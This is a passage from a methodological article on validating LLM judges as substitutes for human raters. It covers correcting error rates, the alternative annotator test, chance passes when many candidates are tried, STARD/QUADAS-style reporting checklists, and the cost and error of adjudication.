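Low specificity also makes the correction magnify errors. For the typical judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the raw rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. Adding judges had limited benefit because all 14 missed the same items, which made up at least a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19% of all invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31%.

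Jain and colleagues got more accurate estimates by combining the votes with human labels. They wrote an equation for the raw rate for each pair of writing model and judge, which gave 196 equations with 42 unknowns, and solved for all the error rates together. Without human labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With one fully labelled model, the largest error matched that of the best vote. With five, the error was 1.2 points, but this is an average over models held out one at a time, which is a less demanding measure than the largest error across all six. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

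### Can the model replace a rater?

Developers who want a decision instead of an accuracy figure can use the alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues, which needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks, for each item, how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators. It then compares the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person with the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, so ties count towards both.

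The model beats that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of the model's labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a statistical adjustment for testing several of them.

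With three annotators and two possible labels, contested items hardly affect the result. When the two remaining annotators disagree, the model and the left-out person each match exactly one of them, so they tie. The difference between the person's share and the model's therefore reduces to

share of items on which the other two agree × (person's score on them − model's score on them)

In the example, two people agree on 79% of items, and a third person matches them on 86.7% of these. With enough items and the 0.2 margin used for expert annotators, a model would pass if it scored above about 61% on the agreed items, since 0.79 × (86.7 − 61.4) is 20 points. A margin of 0.1 raises the requirement to 74%. The comparison is fair to the third person, who did not help choose the agreed items, but the test can pass a model that does much worse than people on the clearest cases. It also doesn't measure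 how the model handles contested items, although with more annotators an uneven split on a contested item does affect the result.

The test also does not measure whether the labels are true. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model, by their measure, always gives the majority's label. If most annotators overlook a clause in a contract, a model that finds it scores worse for doing so. Passing the test therefore supports using the model as a cheaper member of the annotator panel, but it does not provide the sensitivity and specificity needed for the correction.

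Uneven labels can distort the result further. In the SummEval data, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-v3 was the only model that also gave most summaries the top score, and the only one to pass on consistency. But its scores for the dataset as a whole barely correlated with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels in such cases.

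The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, but 11 of the 20 datasets collected by Omar and colleagues did not meet this requirement. Their version avoids it by comparing whole panels. Models passed this version in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

When a developer tests many candidate proxies and keeps the best one, that candidate may have passed by chance. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to the grading of student answers. It tested 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion, or about 56 per criterion. Of these, 2,423 passed, and 90 of the 103 criteria had at least one passing combination. If 56 unsuitable candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time. Candidates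 that share a model or a prompt are not independent, and a pass rate of 42% is far too high to be luck alone, but some of the 90 criteria may have a passing combination only by chance. The paper presents its result as an upper bound on what these models can do. A developer who wants to use the best candidate should test it again on new items.

### What to report

Medicine has standard checklists for reporting and assessing studies of diagnostic tests. STARD covers reporting. Under its 2015 version, a study should define the new test and the reference test, state their timing, and include a diagram of how patients moved through the study, according to the summary in *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*. A version for tests that use AI followed in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's record of *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for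 diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025).

QUADAS helps reviewers assess the risk of bias. The current version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. The University of Bristol lists its four domains as participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. The checklist below adapts these domains to proxies.

| Domain | In a proxy validation | What to report |
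|---|---|---|
| Participants | The items | Their source and dates, how the developers chose them, and every exclusion, including any before labelling |
| Index test | The proxy | Model version, prompt and settings, and whether the developers chose them using the same items |
| Target condition | The reference label | Whether the target is the truth, a set of acceptable labels or a distribution; who the raters and adjudicators were and what they could see |
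| Analysis | The scores | Discarded share; separate scores on agreed and contested items; weights; sensitivity and specificity; intervals; ties and missing answers |

In a short report, the diagram can be a single line. In the example, it would read "500 items sampled, 395 agreed and 105 contested, 100 of each adjudicated." It should also count the items for which the proxy gave no usable answer. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing at first, often because a judge had garbled the required format. Recovering most of them reduced the largest error of the majority vote from 14.8 to 4.8 points.

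Reviewers using QUADAS-3 also judge each accuracy estimate separately, rather than the study as a whole, according to the University of Bristol. This suits proxy validations because one paper can contain both sound and doubtful figures. For example, excluding contested texts weakens Gilardi and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers much less than it weakens their accuracy figures.

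QUADAS-3 also adds a step in which reviewers describe the ideal study before assessing the real ones. Developers could do the same before collecting labels. Writing down which items the proxy will be used on, and what would count as a right answer, makes it harder to decide later that awkward items don't belong.

### Cost, imperfect adjudicators and clear cases

Cost is the most common reason for skipping these steps. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling 5,062 pieces of feedback from five models took 200 person-hours, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, the 1,000 first labels in the example would take 40 hours. If adjudicators needed ten minutes per item, 200 items would take another 33 hours. That would nearly double the cost at the same hourly rate, and specialists charge more. But a developer who filters by agreement also pays for the first 40 hours, then discards a fifth of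 the items.

Working in stages can reduce the cost. Developers can score the proxy on the agreed items first and reject it if it does badly, before paying any adjudicators. If it does well, they can adjudicate 50 items of each kind, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points, and adjudicate more only if the decision is still in doubt. For a low-stakes use, the discarded share and the range of possible accuracies may be enough.

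Adjudicators also make mistakes, probably most often on contested items. Suppose they are wrong on 5% of agreed items and 15% of contested ones, which is 7.1% overall. The proxy's measured accuracy can then differ from its true accuracy by at most 7.1 points, because each wrong label changes the count by at most one item. If the adjudicators' errors are unrelated to the proxy's, the estimate in the example falls from 84.5% to 80.2%. If the proxy makes all the same mistakes, the estimate rises to 91.6%. Because shared mistakes inflate the estimate, adjudicators should not use the proxy, or a closely related model, to help them decide.

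Developers can estimate the adjudicators' error rate by including some items whose answers the developers know from another source, such as a program's output or a later diagnosis. They can also have two adjudicators work separately on some items. If the two often disagree even with all the evidence, the items may have no single right answer, and the developers should reconsider the target before hiring a third adjudicator.

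For some uses, only clear cases matter. A developer may want to know whether a judge catches blatant failures, such as a chatbot answering in the wrong language, and may not care how it rates borderline replies. Researchers may likewise compare algorithms only on the well-understood part of a task, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman did. An agreed subset suits these purposes if its labels are reliable and the claim is limited to that subset. In the example, an accurate claim would be that the two raters agreed on 79% of a random sample and the proxy matched them on 86.7% of those items.

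That claim does not extend to a judge that will rate every reply. If the judge will handle only clear cases, the developers need a rule that identifies them without human labels, such as a minimum confidence from the judge. They should apply the same rule to the validation sample and measure accuracy on every item that passes, including items the raters disagreed on.
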